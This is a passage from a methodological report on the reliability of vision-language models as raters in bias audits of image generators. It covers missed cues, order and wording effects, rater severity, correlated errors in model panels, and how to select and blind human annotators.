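| Supported by the models only | 0 | 2 | 11 |
| Sensitivity | 26% | 54% | 59% |
| False-positive rate | 0% | 1.4% | 6.6% |
| Agreement | 77.5% | 80.4% | 82.9% |

The models had a low false-positive rate, which is the share of orientations without human support that they wrongly supported. Their sensitivity, the share of human-supported orientations that they also supported, was about a quarter in the anticipated variant and just over half in the image-based one. The 240 labels come from only 20 images, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the models clearly missed more orientations than they wrongly supported.

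The last column gives Lyu and colleagues' headline agreement of 82.92%. It stays high despite the missed cues because most orientations are absent from most images. A rater that always answered "not supported" would agree with 69.6% of those human labels. Against the image-based variant's own human labels, agreement is 80.4%, and always answering "not supported" would score 59.6%.

The two sets of human labels also differ. The students found support for 97 orientations after reviewing the image-based lists and 73 after reviewing the anticipated ones. At least nine of the 11 apparent false alarms in the last column counted as correct once the students had seen evidence specific to the image. People may also overlook cues until someone points them out, or a plausible explanation may persuade them to accept a weak cue. If the students were too easily persuaded, the models' true sensitivity would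 be higher than 54%.

### Good evidence rejected

Agreement on individual pieces of evidence was much weaker. For the image-based lists, the students accepted 216 of the 234 entries and the models accepted 142. They agreed on 150 entries, or 64%, and kappa was only 0.124. Kappa is low partly because the students accepted almost everything, but the raw counts also show poor agreement. The models' verification step removed 13 of the 18 entries that the students rejected, but also removed 79 that they accepted.

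Agreement on orientations can still be fairly good because one accepted cue is enough to support an orientation. If a model accepts that the teacher is leaning towards a student but rejects that the other students are listening, its answers still support low power distance. An auditor who only needs the label can tolerate such errors, but they are a problem for anyone who wants to quote the models' evidence in a report, because a rejected cue may well be in the picture.

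The voting rule adds to the omissions. In the image-based variant, Muse Spark alone agreed with the human labels 85.0% of the time, more often than the three-model vote. Across the full benchmark, Gemini accepted only about half as many entries as each of the other two models. When Gemini rejects the evidence, an entry passes only if both of the others accept some of it. Voting helps against errors that only one model makes, but the errors here were mostly failures to notice something, and voting always discards a cue that only one model notices. A stricter rule discards even more. When Lyu and colleagues required all three models to agree, the share of images with support for either individualism or collectivism fell from 73.0% to 36.3%.

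Missed cues can reverse an audit's conclusion. VisionValueBench scores a dimension as the number of images that support only one orientation, minus the number that support only the other, divided by the number that support at least one, so images that support neither are excluded. Suppose 60 images show only a need for certainty and 40 show only tolerance of ambiguity, which gives a true score of +0.20. If the models detect 20% of the first group and 50% of the second, they count 12 and 20, and the score becomes −0.25.

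Something similar may have happened on this dimension. In the human check, the anticipated variant detected none of the ten supported orientations and the image-based variant detected five. Across the full benchmark, the anticipated variant rated five of the six generators as leaning towards tolerance of ambiguity, while the image-based variant rated five of the six as leaning towards a need for certainty.

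### Expectations that override the image

A model's answer may describe what a familiar subject normally looks like instead of what the picture shows. Vo and colleagues tested this with altered pictures of well-known things, including birds with three legs, an Adidas logo with four stripes and flags with an extra star. They tested five models from 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) on seven types of subject.

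The models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly, so they could recognize the subjects. On the altered pictures, their accuracy averaged 17%, and 76% of their answers would have been right for the unaltered versions. For animals with an extra leg, accuracy was 2%. Accuracy was only slightly better, at 25%, on direct questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?"

A simple classifier counted the legs correctly 95% of the time using only the output of the models' vision encoders, the components that convert pictures into numbers. The encoders were therefore probably not the main source of the errors. The language model seems to have given more weight to learned expectations than to the information in the encoders' output.

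Vo and colleagues tried several remedies:

| Remedy | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Removing the background | Rose from 17% to 38% |
| Telling the model to double-check, or to rely only on the image | Rose marginally |
| Giving examples of altered subjects | No improvement |
| Longer reasoning | Rose to about 40% on a subset of questions, then fell |
| Letting o4-mini crop and zoom with tools | Rose from 23% to 25% |

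The tools made little difference partly because o4-mini used them on only 30% of the questions. Newer models may do better on the test as a whole, though GPT-5 and Grok-4 made similar errors.

Judging stereotypes is very different from counting legs, but the same problem could occur. A picture of a woman working as a mover is unusual, much as a picture of a five-legged dog is. A model that relies on what is typical instead of what the picture shows will make most of its mistakes on such pictures, so an audit would underestimate how often a generator contradicts stereotypes.

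Removing the background was the most effective of these remedies, but it suits only some bias ratings. An auditor who wants to know the mover's perceived gender can crop the picture to the person so that the van and boxes don't influence the answer. The background has to stay if the question is whether the setting is stereotypical, because it contains the evidence needed to answer.

### Text that outweighs the image

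*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* found that seeing the image made little difference to how accurately models chose between two written answers about it. GPT-4o's choice matched people's preference 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it. Across six models and two benchmarks, adding the image changed accuracy by −1 to +4 percentage points.

The main reason appears to be informativeness bias, a preference for the more detailed answer. In one example, the rater model had to choose between two answers to a question about the name of a park. One answer gave a name and claimed it was carved on a bench, while the other correctly stated that no name was visible. The model chose the invented name, even though it correctly replied that the image doesn't show the name when it had to answer the question itself.

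To measure the bias, the researchers had GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair was more informative, without seeing the image. As a rater, GPT-4o was right 85.3% of the time when people preferred the more informative answer, but only 26.3% of the time when they preferred the less informative one. A preference for longer answers doesn't fully explain this 59-point gap, because it was still 45 points when the two answers were about equally long. The overall accuracy looked good because people preferred the less informative answer in only 32% of the pairs.

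The paper's remedy, BIRCH, has the model correct both answers against the image, merge the corrected versions into one reference text, and compare the original answers with that text. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 66.5% to 75.8%. On the pairs where the more informative answer was worse, accuracy rose from 26.3% to 45.3%, still below chance. Having the model write its own answer first and use that as the reference didn't raise GPT-4o's accuracy. In a test with a smaller model, BIRCH took about twice as long as ordinary rating.

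Most bias audits don't ask a model to choose between two written answers, so the size of this effect doesn't transfer directly. The risk is greatest when a model reviews another model's explanation, such as "the stained shirt and clenched jaw suggest a rough, uneducated man". The verifying models in VisionValueBench reviewed such explanations but erred in the opposite direction, rejecting too many, possibly because they had to describe the image before considering the proposed evidence. That step would be easy to add to a rubric, but Lyu and colleagues didn't test it on its own.

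### Men by default

When a picture doesn't show someone's gender, some models guess "male" even for jobs that mostly women do. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on generated pictures of faceless or obscured people in 15 occupations, with 60 pictures per occupation. A human checker discarded any picture with visible signs of gender. The models described what the pictured person was doing and, in a separate request, had to guess male or female.

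Three of the four models almost never mentioned gender in their descriptions. When forced to guess, the models labelled hairdressers male in 88–97% of pictures and babysitters in 72–97%, although women hold more than 90% of both jobs in the United States. They labelled nurses male in 33–58% of their guesses. Makeup artist was the only occupation that all four models consistently labelled female. Asking for reasons didn't necessarily help. In one example, a model wrote that people typically associate flower shops with women, then guessed that the florist was a man.

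This complicates the example from the start of the report, in which a rater model labelled CEOs as men and nurses as women when their faces were hidden. Suppose a generator draws 100 hairdressers, 80 clearly women and 20 seen from behind. If the rater labels 90% of the hidden figures male, the audit reports 82% women. Suppose the generator also draws 100 construction workers, 80 clearly men and 20 hidden. If the rater labels all the hidden figures male, the audit reports 100% men. The generator then appears to stereotype construction workers more, even though the visible figures are equally one-sided in both sets.

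The researchers also measured gender associations inside the models. They compared the model's internal representation of each image patch with a balanced list of male and female words, such as "father" and "girl", and checked which gender predominated among the 20 closest words. They repeated this at each layer, or processing stage, of the network. For babysitters, the internal representations leaned female even though the models mostly answered "male". Male associations grew stronger towards the final layers, while female associations peaked in the middle layers and then faded. Changing a figure's clothes from blue to pink considerably weakened the male association, so these models apparently use clothing colour as evidence of gender.

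The simplest precaution is to allow "unknown" as an answer and never ask for a guess, since most of these models avoided mentioning gender when they could. But this doesn't help anyone who uses the models' internal representations directly, for example to sort images by similarity, because those representations contain the associations too.

### The rater's own preferences

A rater model may also score the same content differently depending on who is in the picture. An early test comes from *MJ-BENCH* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for models that give feedback to image generators. The team edited pictures to vary the person's age, race, gender, nationality and religion for 80 occupations, and the person's age, race and gender for 60 university subjects. Each rater scored how likely the person was to have that occupation or study that subject. The benchmark defines an unbiased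 rater as one that gives everyone the same score.

One measure in Chen and colleagues' study is the share of picture pairs whose scores differ by less than a set threshold. CLIP's share was 57.4%, so the person's demographic traits changed the score by at least the threshold in more than two-fifths of pairs. The study reports that VLMs generally did better on bias than CLIP and similar scoring models. The models it tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3, are now old, so its design is more useful today than its rankings.

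Another measure, the equality score, is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. It can be close to 1 even when the ratings differ a lot. If a rater gives a male engineer 8 out of 10 and an otherwise identical female engineer 6, the equality score is 0.93. A rater that gives every picture a 5 gets a perfect 1, although its scores contain no information about the pictures.

The question itself is also a problem, because most construction workers are men, and a model that rates a man as more likely to be one may be accurately reflecting labour statistics. The benchmark counts this as bias. That makes sense for feedback that will train a generator, but the result doesn't show whether the model would apply a stereotype rubric unfairly.

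An auditor can avoid this problem by asking about something that the edit didn't change. For example, the auditor could take a picture of a male CEO in his office, replace him with a woman, leave the office unchanged, and have the model rate how expensive the office looks in both versions. If the model rates the office as more expensive with the man in it across many such pairs, the difference comes from the rater model, not the generator.

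## Why does the same rubric give different answers?

The same picture can get a different label under the same rubric if the rater model, the order of the options or the wording of the instructions changes. The label may also change when the same model is run again.

### Different thresholds

Dai and colleagues had Qwen3-VL and GPT-5.4 answer the label-blind question about the same 16,470 images, generated from neutral, stereotype and anti-stereotype prompts. The table shows how many images received each combination of answers.

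| | GPT-5.4: stereotype | GPT-5.4: anti-stereotype | GPT-5.4: neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-VL: stereotype** | 5,213 | 77 | 2,463 |
| **Qwen3-VL: anti-stereotype** | 54 | 2,228 | 807 |
| **Qwen3-VL: neither** | 214 | 178 | 5,236 |

GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL agreed on 77% of the images (kappa of about 0.64). They chose opposite attributes for only 131 images (0.8%). In 3,270 of their 3,793 disagreements, Qwen3-VL chose an attribute and GPT-5.4 answered "neither". The reverse happened 392 times.

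A difference in threshold would produce this pattern. Suppose some pictures show the mover's bearded face and others show only a broad back behind a box. Both models may treat the back as weak evidence of a man, but one labels the picture "man" and the other labels it "neither". They will then often disagree but rarely contradict each other. A difference in threshold doesn't explain the 392 reverse cases and the 131 contradictions, which make up about 14% of the disagreements.

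This difference explains the two default rates given earlier for neutral images, 52.5% under Qwen3-VL and 37.0% under GPT-5.4. An auditor who rated an old generator with Qwen3-VL and its successor with GPT-5.4 could report an improvement of 15.5 points even if both generators produced identical images.

Comparisons within one rater model are safer than comparisons across rater models. The two rater models ranked the 11 types of stereotype by default rate in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.91). In both models' ratings, Qwen-Image followed requests for the stereotype more often than requests for its opposite, but the gap was 23.9 points with Qwen3-VL and 13.6 with GPT-5.4.

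None of this shows which threshold is closer to the one people use, because the volunteers in the human check never answered the label-blind question.

### A compressed scale

Models can also differ in how far apart they score the images on the 0–5 scale. Dai and colleagues had three models score 2,673 images, which form 891 sets with one image from each type of prompt.

| Rater model | Anti-stereotype (mean) | Neutral (mean) | Stereotype (mean) | Stereotype image scored higher | Stereotype and anti-stereotype tied |
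|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 0.90 | 3.22 | 4.11 | 86.4% | 11.8% |
| Gemma-4 | 0.99 | 2.22 | 3.19 | 68.5% | 26.4% |
| InternVL3 | 1.27 | 1.65 | 2.32 | 52.4% | 39.3% |

InternVL3 compressed the scale, scoring stereotype images only about one point higher than anti-stereotype ones on average, compared with more than three points for Qwen3-VL. Stretching InternVL3's scores afterwards would not separate images that had received the same score.

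The compression changed a conclusion about reducing bias. Three methods that used the specific stereotype for each prompt raised the combined score for stereotypes and prompt matching by 6.1, 7.5 and 13.5 points when Qwen3-VL rated the images. When InternVL3 rated them, the changes were −1.9, +1.9 and −2.5 points, none of them statistically significant. Yet all three methods lowered the average stereotype score under both models.

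The difference comes from the formula for the combined score, which gives a matching image 1 − b/5 for a stereotype score of b. Before any change to the generator, an image with the average neutral score received about 0.36 under Qwen3-VL and 0.67 under InternVL3. InternVL3's scores therefore had less room to improve and fell further each time an image stopped matching its prompt. The method with the largest gain under Qwen3-VL cut the share of matching images from 93.5% to 77.7%, which cancelled its benefit under InternVL3. Reporting the stereotype score and the matching rate separately would show this trade-off.

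Correlations don't reveal such differences in scale. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared 11 models that scored essays. All had similar correlations with human scores, from 0.47 to 0.56, but their severity varied 8 to 15 times as much as the differences between two trained human raters would suggest. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) reports a related problem with images. For natural images, an interval around a model's score had to cover about 40% of the scale, or two points on a scale from 0 to 5, to reliably contain the reference score, even though models could often rank the items well.

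A statistical model can correct for severity. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies the many-facet Rasch model to ratings of hate speech. In its standard form, the model describes the choice between two neighbouring grades, k − 1 and k:

log(P_k / P_{k−1}) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

P_k is the probability of grade k, θ is how strongly the item has the property, δ is the difficulty of the question, α is the rater's severity, and τ_k is the threshold for grade k. If one rater chooses the higher grade 50% of the time, a rater whose α is 1.1 higher chooses it 25% of the time.

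*GIM* (2026), a benchmark graded by five judge models, found that the judges' leniency differed by up to 1.10 on this kind of scale. Its correction works only for models calibrated together on the same items, so an auditor would have to calibrate a new rater the same way before correcting its scores. Subtracting a constant wouldn't correct InternVL3's scores either, because they were higher than Qwen3-VL's for anti-stereotype images and lower for stereotype images.

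### Context that should not matter

In September 2026, Omar and colleagues tested whether VLMs can disregard an irrelevant image. Their Misleading-Image Stress Test (MIST) has 200 sentences, each with a phrase that can be figurative or literal, such as "kicked the bucket", and four possible labels. The 13 models labelled each sentence without an image, with an image of the meaning used in the sentence, and with an image of the opposite meaning. The instructions were to ignore the image, so neither image should have changed any label.

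Attaching the matching image changed 20.5% of the labels, and attaching the misleading one changed 19.4%. The rates ranged from about 10% for GPT-5.2 to about 40% for Qwen2-VL-7B, an older and smaller model. For comparison, keeping the image but deleting the instruction to ignore it changed 11.6%.

When a model gave different labels with the two images, only 37% of the differences were toward the meaning the misleading image showed, so most of the changes didn't follow the content of the pictures.

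Agreement with the human majority stayed at about 54% because gains and losses cancelled out. Suppose a model matches people on 108 of the 200 sentences, and an image changes 40 of its labels. If 12 correct labels become wrong, 12 wrong labels become correct and 16 wrong labels change to other wrong labels, the model still matches people on 108 sentences. You would have to compare the labels item by item to see that a fifth of them changed.

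MIST tests the labelling of idioms, using images that are irrelevant by design. In a bias audit the image is the evidence, so the 20% doesn't estimate how unstable bias ratings are. But audits also contain material that shouldn't affect a label, such as the file paths in Kolli and colleagues' inputs. An auditor can remove this material from a sample of requests and count how many labels change. Even changes that cancel out overall can distort a comparison between generators if the irrelevant material differs between them, for example because each generator's images are in a folder named after it.

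### The order of the options

Seo's October 2026 audit of image selection found that the order of the images can change a model's choice. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL had to choose the best image for each prompt three times, with the images in a different order each time. It chose the first image 49% of the time, versus 28% expected by chance, and reordering changed its choice on 60% of the prompts. For a prompt about children at a Chilean family lunch, it always chose the first image, so the order determined whether it picked the image that people had rated 0, 0.5 or 0.83 out of 1 for matching the prompt.

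The preference remained when Seo replaced the letters labelling the images with arbitrary codes, so the letters were not the cause. The larger version, with 8 billion parameters, did better, choosing the first image 27% of the time, which is close to chance. Its choice still changed with the order of the images on 43% of the prompts, so a model can be sensitive to order without favouring any position.

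*EditReward* (2025) found that Gemini 2.0 Flash was right in 55.3% of comparisons when the better image was always on the left and 50.2% when it was always on the right. Shuffling the options prevents such a preference for one position from systematically favouring one answer. The label-blind question already has this protection. But shuffling doesn't correct the label of any single image. To find out how many labels depend on order, an auditor has to ask about the same images with the options in both orders.

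Seo also took a majority vote of the smaller model's choices across the three orders. The measure of success was the human rating of the chosen image minus the average rating of the available images. Voting raised this difference from 0.039 to 0.065, but required running the model three times as often.

### Wording and repeated runs

A model can give different labels when the same request is repeated. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) used GPT-5.4-mini to judge stereotypes in 200 written responses twice, at a setting meant to minimise randomness. The model gave the same stereotype label 94% of the time. The changes were concentrated in long responses with scores near the cut-off for calling a response stereotyped, where a small change in score can reverse the label. The way a model is hosted can also affect its answers slightly. In a test by Dai and colleagues, a local copy of Qwen3-VL and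 one accessed online agreed on 96% of 450 images.

Repeating the request and averaging the answers reduces this kind of noise, but it can't correct a threshold that is too strict or an effect of the rubric's wording. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), switching to equivalent instructions reversed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, even though each majority came from 20 repeated trials. Scores for images may be especially sensitive to wording, since *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that they varied more between versions of a prompt than scores for text did.

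*JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of sensitivity to wording, points out that a simple comparison of two prompts mixes the effect of the wording with the model's noise. If rewording a rubric changes 10% of the labels and rerunning the identical rubric changes 6%, the wording accounts for only part of the 10%, so an auditor needs both tests.

### When agreement between models helps

Using several rater models can help. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) describes a committee of models that marks invented passages in text written by VLMs. Marking a passage when at least two members flagged it gave better overall results than any single member did.

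How much a panel adds depends on whether its members make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measure this with an effective number of raters:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of raters and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten models with a correlation of 0.21 give 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, so on this measure they provide as much information as 3.5 independent raters. The table gives results for 400 pairs of written answers, where the task was to pick the better answer in each pair.

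| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Six frontier and five open models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three models in the second row come from different companies, yet they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Adding weaker models to the six frontier models doubled the panel's effective number and slightly improved its majority vote. But an auditor can't choose a panel by its effective number alone, because the mixed panel still did worse than the three strong models on this dataset, although it did better on a second dataset about safety.

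In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found even less benefit from combining models. Nine models from seven families classified how pairs of sentences relate, but on the main dataset they were worth only 2.2 independent raters. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time. The best single model matched or beat the panel on all three sentence-pair datasets.

These are text tasks, so the correlations may differ for bias ratings, but models also share errors when they evaluate answers about images. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), two models estimated how often another model answered as if it had seen the right image when the image was missing or unrelated. They estimated 39% and 49%, while the human figure was 25%. Averaging the two models' estimates gives 44%, which is still far above the human figure.

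In Seo's audit, the small Qwen3-VL chose the same image in all three presentation orders on 121 prompts, and those choices were 0.141 better than the average available image. On the other 179 prompts, its choices were slightly worse than average. A choice based only on position would change with the order, so requiring agreement across orders removed the model's main type of error.

On the 59 prompts where Qwen3-VL agreed with SmolVLM2, a weaker model that also favoured early positions, Qwen3-VL's choices were 0.060 worse than average. On the remaining prompts they were 0.064 better. Agreement with CLIP, by contrast, was a sign of a better choice, probably because CLIP scores each image separately and can't be influenced by order. For the larger Qwen3-VL, which had no strong preference for a position, keeping only the unanimous choices mostly discarded good ones. An agreement check therefore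 has to suit the particular rater's errors, and an auditor who changes the rater has to test the check again.

A panel also needs a rule for combining labels, and the rule sets a new threshold. Qwen3-VL and GPT-5.4 both chose the stereotype for 32% of all the images they labelled, and at least one of them did for 49%. Dai and colleagues recommend reporting results from two models of different families, along with their agreement, which at least shows readers how much the results depend on the rater.

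The auditor should also avoid treating different models' votes on the same image as independent. Ten models rating 100 images produce 1,000 labels, but the sample size is still 100. Hossain and colleagues compared good and bad answers in random samples of 100 pairs. The difference was statistically significant in 79% of the samples when they treated every vote as independent, compared with 52% when they counted each pair once.

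### Scored examples and narrower questions

Showing a model examples scored by experts can bring its scores closer to theirs. *Evidence-Grounded Trustworthy Multimodal Reasoning and Evaluation Benchmark in Complex Urban Scenes* (2026) reports that a rater model scored about 8 points too high with a simple prompt. A detailed rubric reduced the gap, and adding difficult cases with expert scores and explanations cut it to 0.6 points or less.

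A model can learn from scored examples where scores usually fall without learning to tell good items from bad ones. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), scored examples brought models' essay marks much closer to the human marks on average, but the rank correlation between them was still only 0.03, indistinguishable from zero. In a bias audit, examples could correct the average stereotype score while the model still ranked the wrong images as the most stereotyped.

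Narrower questions can also make models agree more with each other. *LH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, replaced general levels such as "Inadequate" and "Expert" with conditions a rater can check, and cut the number of rubrics from eight to four. Kappa between the judge models rose by 0.15. On a stereotype scale, an auditor might define a 4 as "both the person and the clothing fit the stereotype" instead of "prominent".

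However, higher agreement among models doesn't guarantee higher agreement with people. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a language model split rubrics into smaller criteria, and the researchers used disagreement among five judge models to choose which clauses to clarify. The edited rubrics increased agreement among the models but not their agreement with humans. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) shows how models can agree on the wrong standard. Every judge model passed at least 95.8% of a set of correct reports with a checklist written by hand, but at most 4.2% with one generated by a model.

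### Stable for the wrong reason

A rater model can also give consistent answers because it ignores the rubric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the criteria in rubrics for medical conversations, so every verdict should have changed. Only 17% of the verdicts changed for one model's responses, and only 32% for another's.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, found the same problem with images. Rater models judged from pictures whether a simulated agent moving through a grid had completed its task. GPT-5.4's verdicts were perfectly consistent between two layouts of the pictures, but this was because it nearly always answered "fail". It accepted only 6% of the successful attempts.

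Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend testing both whether answers stay stable and whether they respond to changes that matter. For the label-blind question about the mover, swapping the two options should leave the answer unchanged, and replacing the man in the picture with a woman should change it.

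## Who should check the labels, and how should the check be run?

A rater model can pass every test of stability and still apply the rubric differently from people, so an audit also needs human reference labels. So far, these have often come from a study's own authors or members of their research group. Two authors checked GPT-4o's answers for Barve and colleagues, who call this step an "expert evaluation". Four authors labelled the images for Park and colleagues, and twelve unpaid student volunteers from the research group did so for Dai and colleagues. *Order Is Not Layout* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that image generators tend to put the person mentioned first in the prompt on the left. For that study, "expert annotators" labelled 2,400 outputs by following its written protocol.

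### What makes someone an expert?

An expert could be someone who has practised applying the rubric, someone who has studied stereotypes, or a member of the group in the picture.

Practice with a rubric makes people apply it more consistently. The four authors at KAIST, who had designed their study together, reached a kappa of 0.98 in the pilot. All of Barve's co-authors, including the two who later checked GPT-4o, had discussed example pictures before the team wrote its questions. People this familiar with a rubric can tell whether a model applies it as intended, but they are less likely to notice where it is unclear because they can fill any gap from memory.

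Scholarly knowledge of stereotypes helps raters recognise motifs that look harmless to people who don't know their history. None of these four studies reports choosing raters for this knowledge. A scholar of stereotypes is probably most useful before labelling starts, when the team decides which cues the rubric should cover, and at the end, for the hard cases.

People who belong to a group, or have long been familiar with it, know things that are hard to put into a rubric. Park and colleagues, who work in South Korea, noticed that images for Korean prompts mixed Japanese or Chinese writing into the Korean text and showed overly traditional East Asian scenes. A rater who can't read Korean would probably have missed the mixed writing.

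Familiarity can also make a stereotype look normal. Barve and colleagues interviewed 17 people about what they expected to see for prompts such as "a photo of a Bangladeshi person". The participants rarely mentioned gender or ethnicity unprompted, and some preferred the stereotypical pictures. One said they would accept a picture with a beard and the expected clothes. Another thought a set of light-skinned, feminine faces fitted "a beautiful person", but preferred a more varied set after seeing it. If the form asks whether a picture looks right, raters may approve it because it is stereotypical.

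The choice of raters should depend on the label. Ordinary viewers from the intended audience are a good reference for perceived gender or age, because the audit measures their perception. Raters who judge stereotypes need training in the rubric, and some of them should belong to the groups depicted.

### How much does a rater's background matter?

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a dataset called DIVE. The team recruited raters through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and analysed the answers of 637 people who had passed attention checks. The raters were spread almost evenly over 30 groups defined by two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. Each person saw about 50 of 1,000 generated images with their prompts, and rated on a five-point scale how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find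 it. The team chose 450 of the images for possible bias and the rest for sexual or violent content.

The raters agreed poorly overall (inter-rater reliability was 0.24), partly because the team deliberately favoured images that had divided earlier raters. The raters' backgrounds explained only a little of the disagreement. The table shows how likely a rater from one group was to give a higher score than a rater from another, where 0.5 means no difference.

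| Comparison | Harm to oneself | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women scoring higher than men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black raters scoring higher than White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Ages 18–27 scoring higher than ages 44 and over | 0.503 | 0.502 |

Women and men, and Black and White raters, differed less when they estimated how others would react. Asking raters "would people find this stereotypical?" may therefore hide some of the variation that a diverse panel is supposed to reveal.

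Combinations of traits mattered more than single ones. Rastogi and colleagues divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with everyone else. This ratio was 1.39 for Black raters aged 18–27 and 1.30 for those aged 28–43, but only 1.06 for Black raters aged 44 and over. In most other groups, two members agreed about as much as two people from different groups (a ratio close to 1), so one Latina rater can't represent Latina viewers in general.

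Small average differences can still change whether a particular image is flagged. The team simulated panels of five raters, about the size many safety evaluations use. For South Asian, Latinx and Black raters, 24 to 28 of the 450 bias images (5–6%) were likely to be flagged by a panel from that group and passed by a panel of everyone else. A shift of this size would matter a great deal in an audit where only 8% of images contain a stereotype.

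DIVE also includes labels from people trained in a safety policy, five for each image. Their majority vote missed many harmful images that the diverse raters caught, especially images involving bias. Part of this gap comes from how the images were selected. The team gave priority to images with three "unsafe" labels out of six, one of which always came from the person who had submitted the image as unsafe. Three of the five trained raters had said "safe" for these images, so the comparison favoured images that the trained majority had already passed. The dataset also has no demographic information about the trained raters, so the effect of their training can't be separated from that of their background.

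Recruiting like this is expensive. At 22.50 US dollars each, the 637 raters cost about 14,300 dollars for 1,000 images. Having a model imitate the missing groups is not yet a good substitute. Rastogi and colleagues told a small Gemma model to answer as a member of a given group, and its scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.23 with that group's ratings. (Without the instruction it was 0.02.)

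Most audits can't afford to recruit raters from thirty groups, but they can recruit several from each group their main findings concern and report those raters' labels separately. For example, an audit of images of "a Bangladeshi person" should include several Bangladeshi raters.

### One label or the whole spread?

Suppose three of five raters see a stereotype in a CEO's dark suit. The auditor can record a single "yes" or keep the 3–2 split.

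One label is useful because kappa and sensitivity are easiest to calculate against a single reference, and because some disagreement is just noise. One rater may have clicked the wrong button. Another may have had to guess because the rubric doesn't mention ordinary work clothes, which an added sentence would fix. Such disagreements shouldn't be treated as differences in perspective.

The main objection to a majority vote is that it deletes a consistent minority. If two raters out of ten belong to the group in the picture, and only they recognise an insult, the final label is "no stereotype" and nothing in the data shows that anyone objected. Screening raters by their agreement with the others carries the same risk. Dai and colleagues excluded one volunteer whose ratings had correlated poorly with the rest in both rounds, but a careful rater with an unusual view could produce the same pattern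 as a careless one. They also collected no personal data, so nobody can check whether background played a role. Attention checks, which Rastogi and colleagues used, are a fairer way to find careless raters.

Sometimes there is no single right answer. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguity, where the rater lacks context, from vagueness, where the concept itself is poorly defined, and gives "stereotype" as an example of a vague concept. A mover seen from behind is an example of ambiguity. Whether the CEO's suit counts as a stereotype is a case of vagueness, which a sharper image wouldn't resolve.

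The main point Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* is that forcing experts to choose one answer loses information when validating a rater model. For example, two panels could both split 50–50 on whether the suit is a stereotype. In one panel, half the experts are sure it is and half are sure it isn't. In the other, every expert thinks either answer is defensible and picks one more or less at random. The recorded answers look the same, but a model that answers "yes" contradicts half of the first panel and nobody in the second.

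The paper illustrated the consequences with five models that rated the toxicity of online comments. The human raters had to choose a single answer, so the data don't show how many of those who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". The paper therefore calculated the results under several assumptions about that number. A comment counted as toxic if at least half of the raters would accept that label. The table shows how often two of the models made the same decision as people.

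| Share who would also have accepted "toxic" | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% |
| 30% | 55% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

Sonnet had the best agreement with the majority label in every row, because that label doesn't depend on the assumed percentage. Yet at 30% it did about a third worse than the best model. The percentages are assumed and the task is text, so the table is weak evidence of how either model would rate images. But it shows that choosing a rater by the usual agreement rate can lead to the wrong choice when many items have two defensible answers.

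An easy remedy is to give human raters the option "both answers are defensible", separate from "the image doesn't show enough to tell". In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, one rating per item on a form with such an option was as useful for choosing a model as three ratings per item on a form without it.

The auditor can produce a single label for each image without losing the spread of ratings by storing every rater's original answer and deriving the label by a rule fixed in advance. The auditor can then calculate the agreement rate twice, with and without the contested images. If agreement is high only when the contested images are left out, the auditor should report that the model's good result applies only to the clear cases. Raters can discuss their answers to improve the rubric, but only after their independent labels are saved.

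### Blind labels from at least two people

The raters should label each image before they see the model's answer. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested the effect of showing people a model's suggestions in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers, who made more than 7,000 annotations on subjective tasks. The suggestions made the workers more confident and moved their labels towards the model's, but did not make them faster.

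This matters most when the same labels are used to grade the model. The study measured performance with the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flagged items that are correct and runs from 0 to 1. For some labels, the F1 score was up to 0.56 higher when the reference labels came from people who had seen the suggestions than when they came from people working alone. A difference that large could move a model's score from poor to excellent even though its answers stayed the same. The 88% accuracy that Barve and colleagues reported may be inflated in the same way.

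Human raters shouldn't know which generator made an image or whether it comes from before or after an attempt to reduce bias. Otherwise they may find the improvement they expect. But they should get the same information about the task as the model. Dai and colleagues showed volunteers the three images of a scene together on a form, so the volunteers could compare a male mover with a female one before choosing a score, while the models rated each image by itself.

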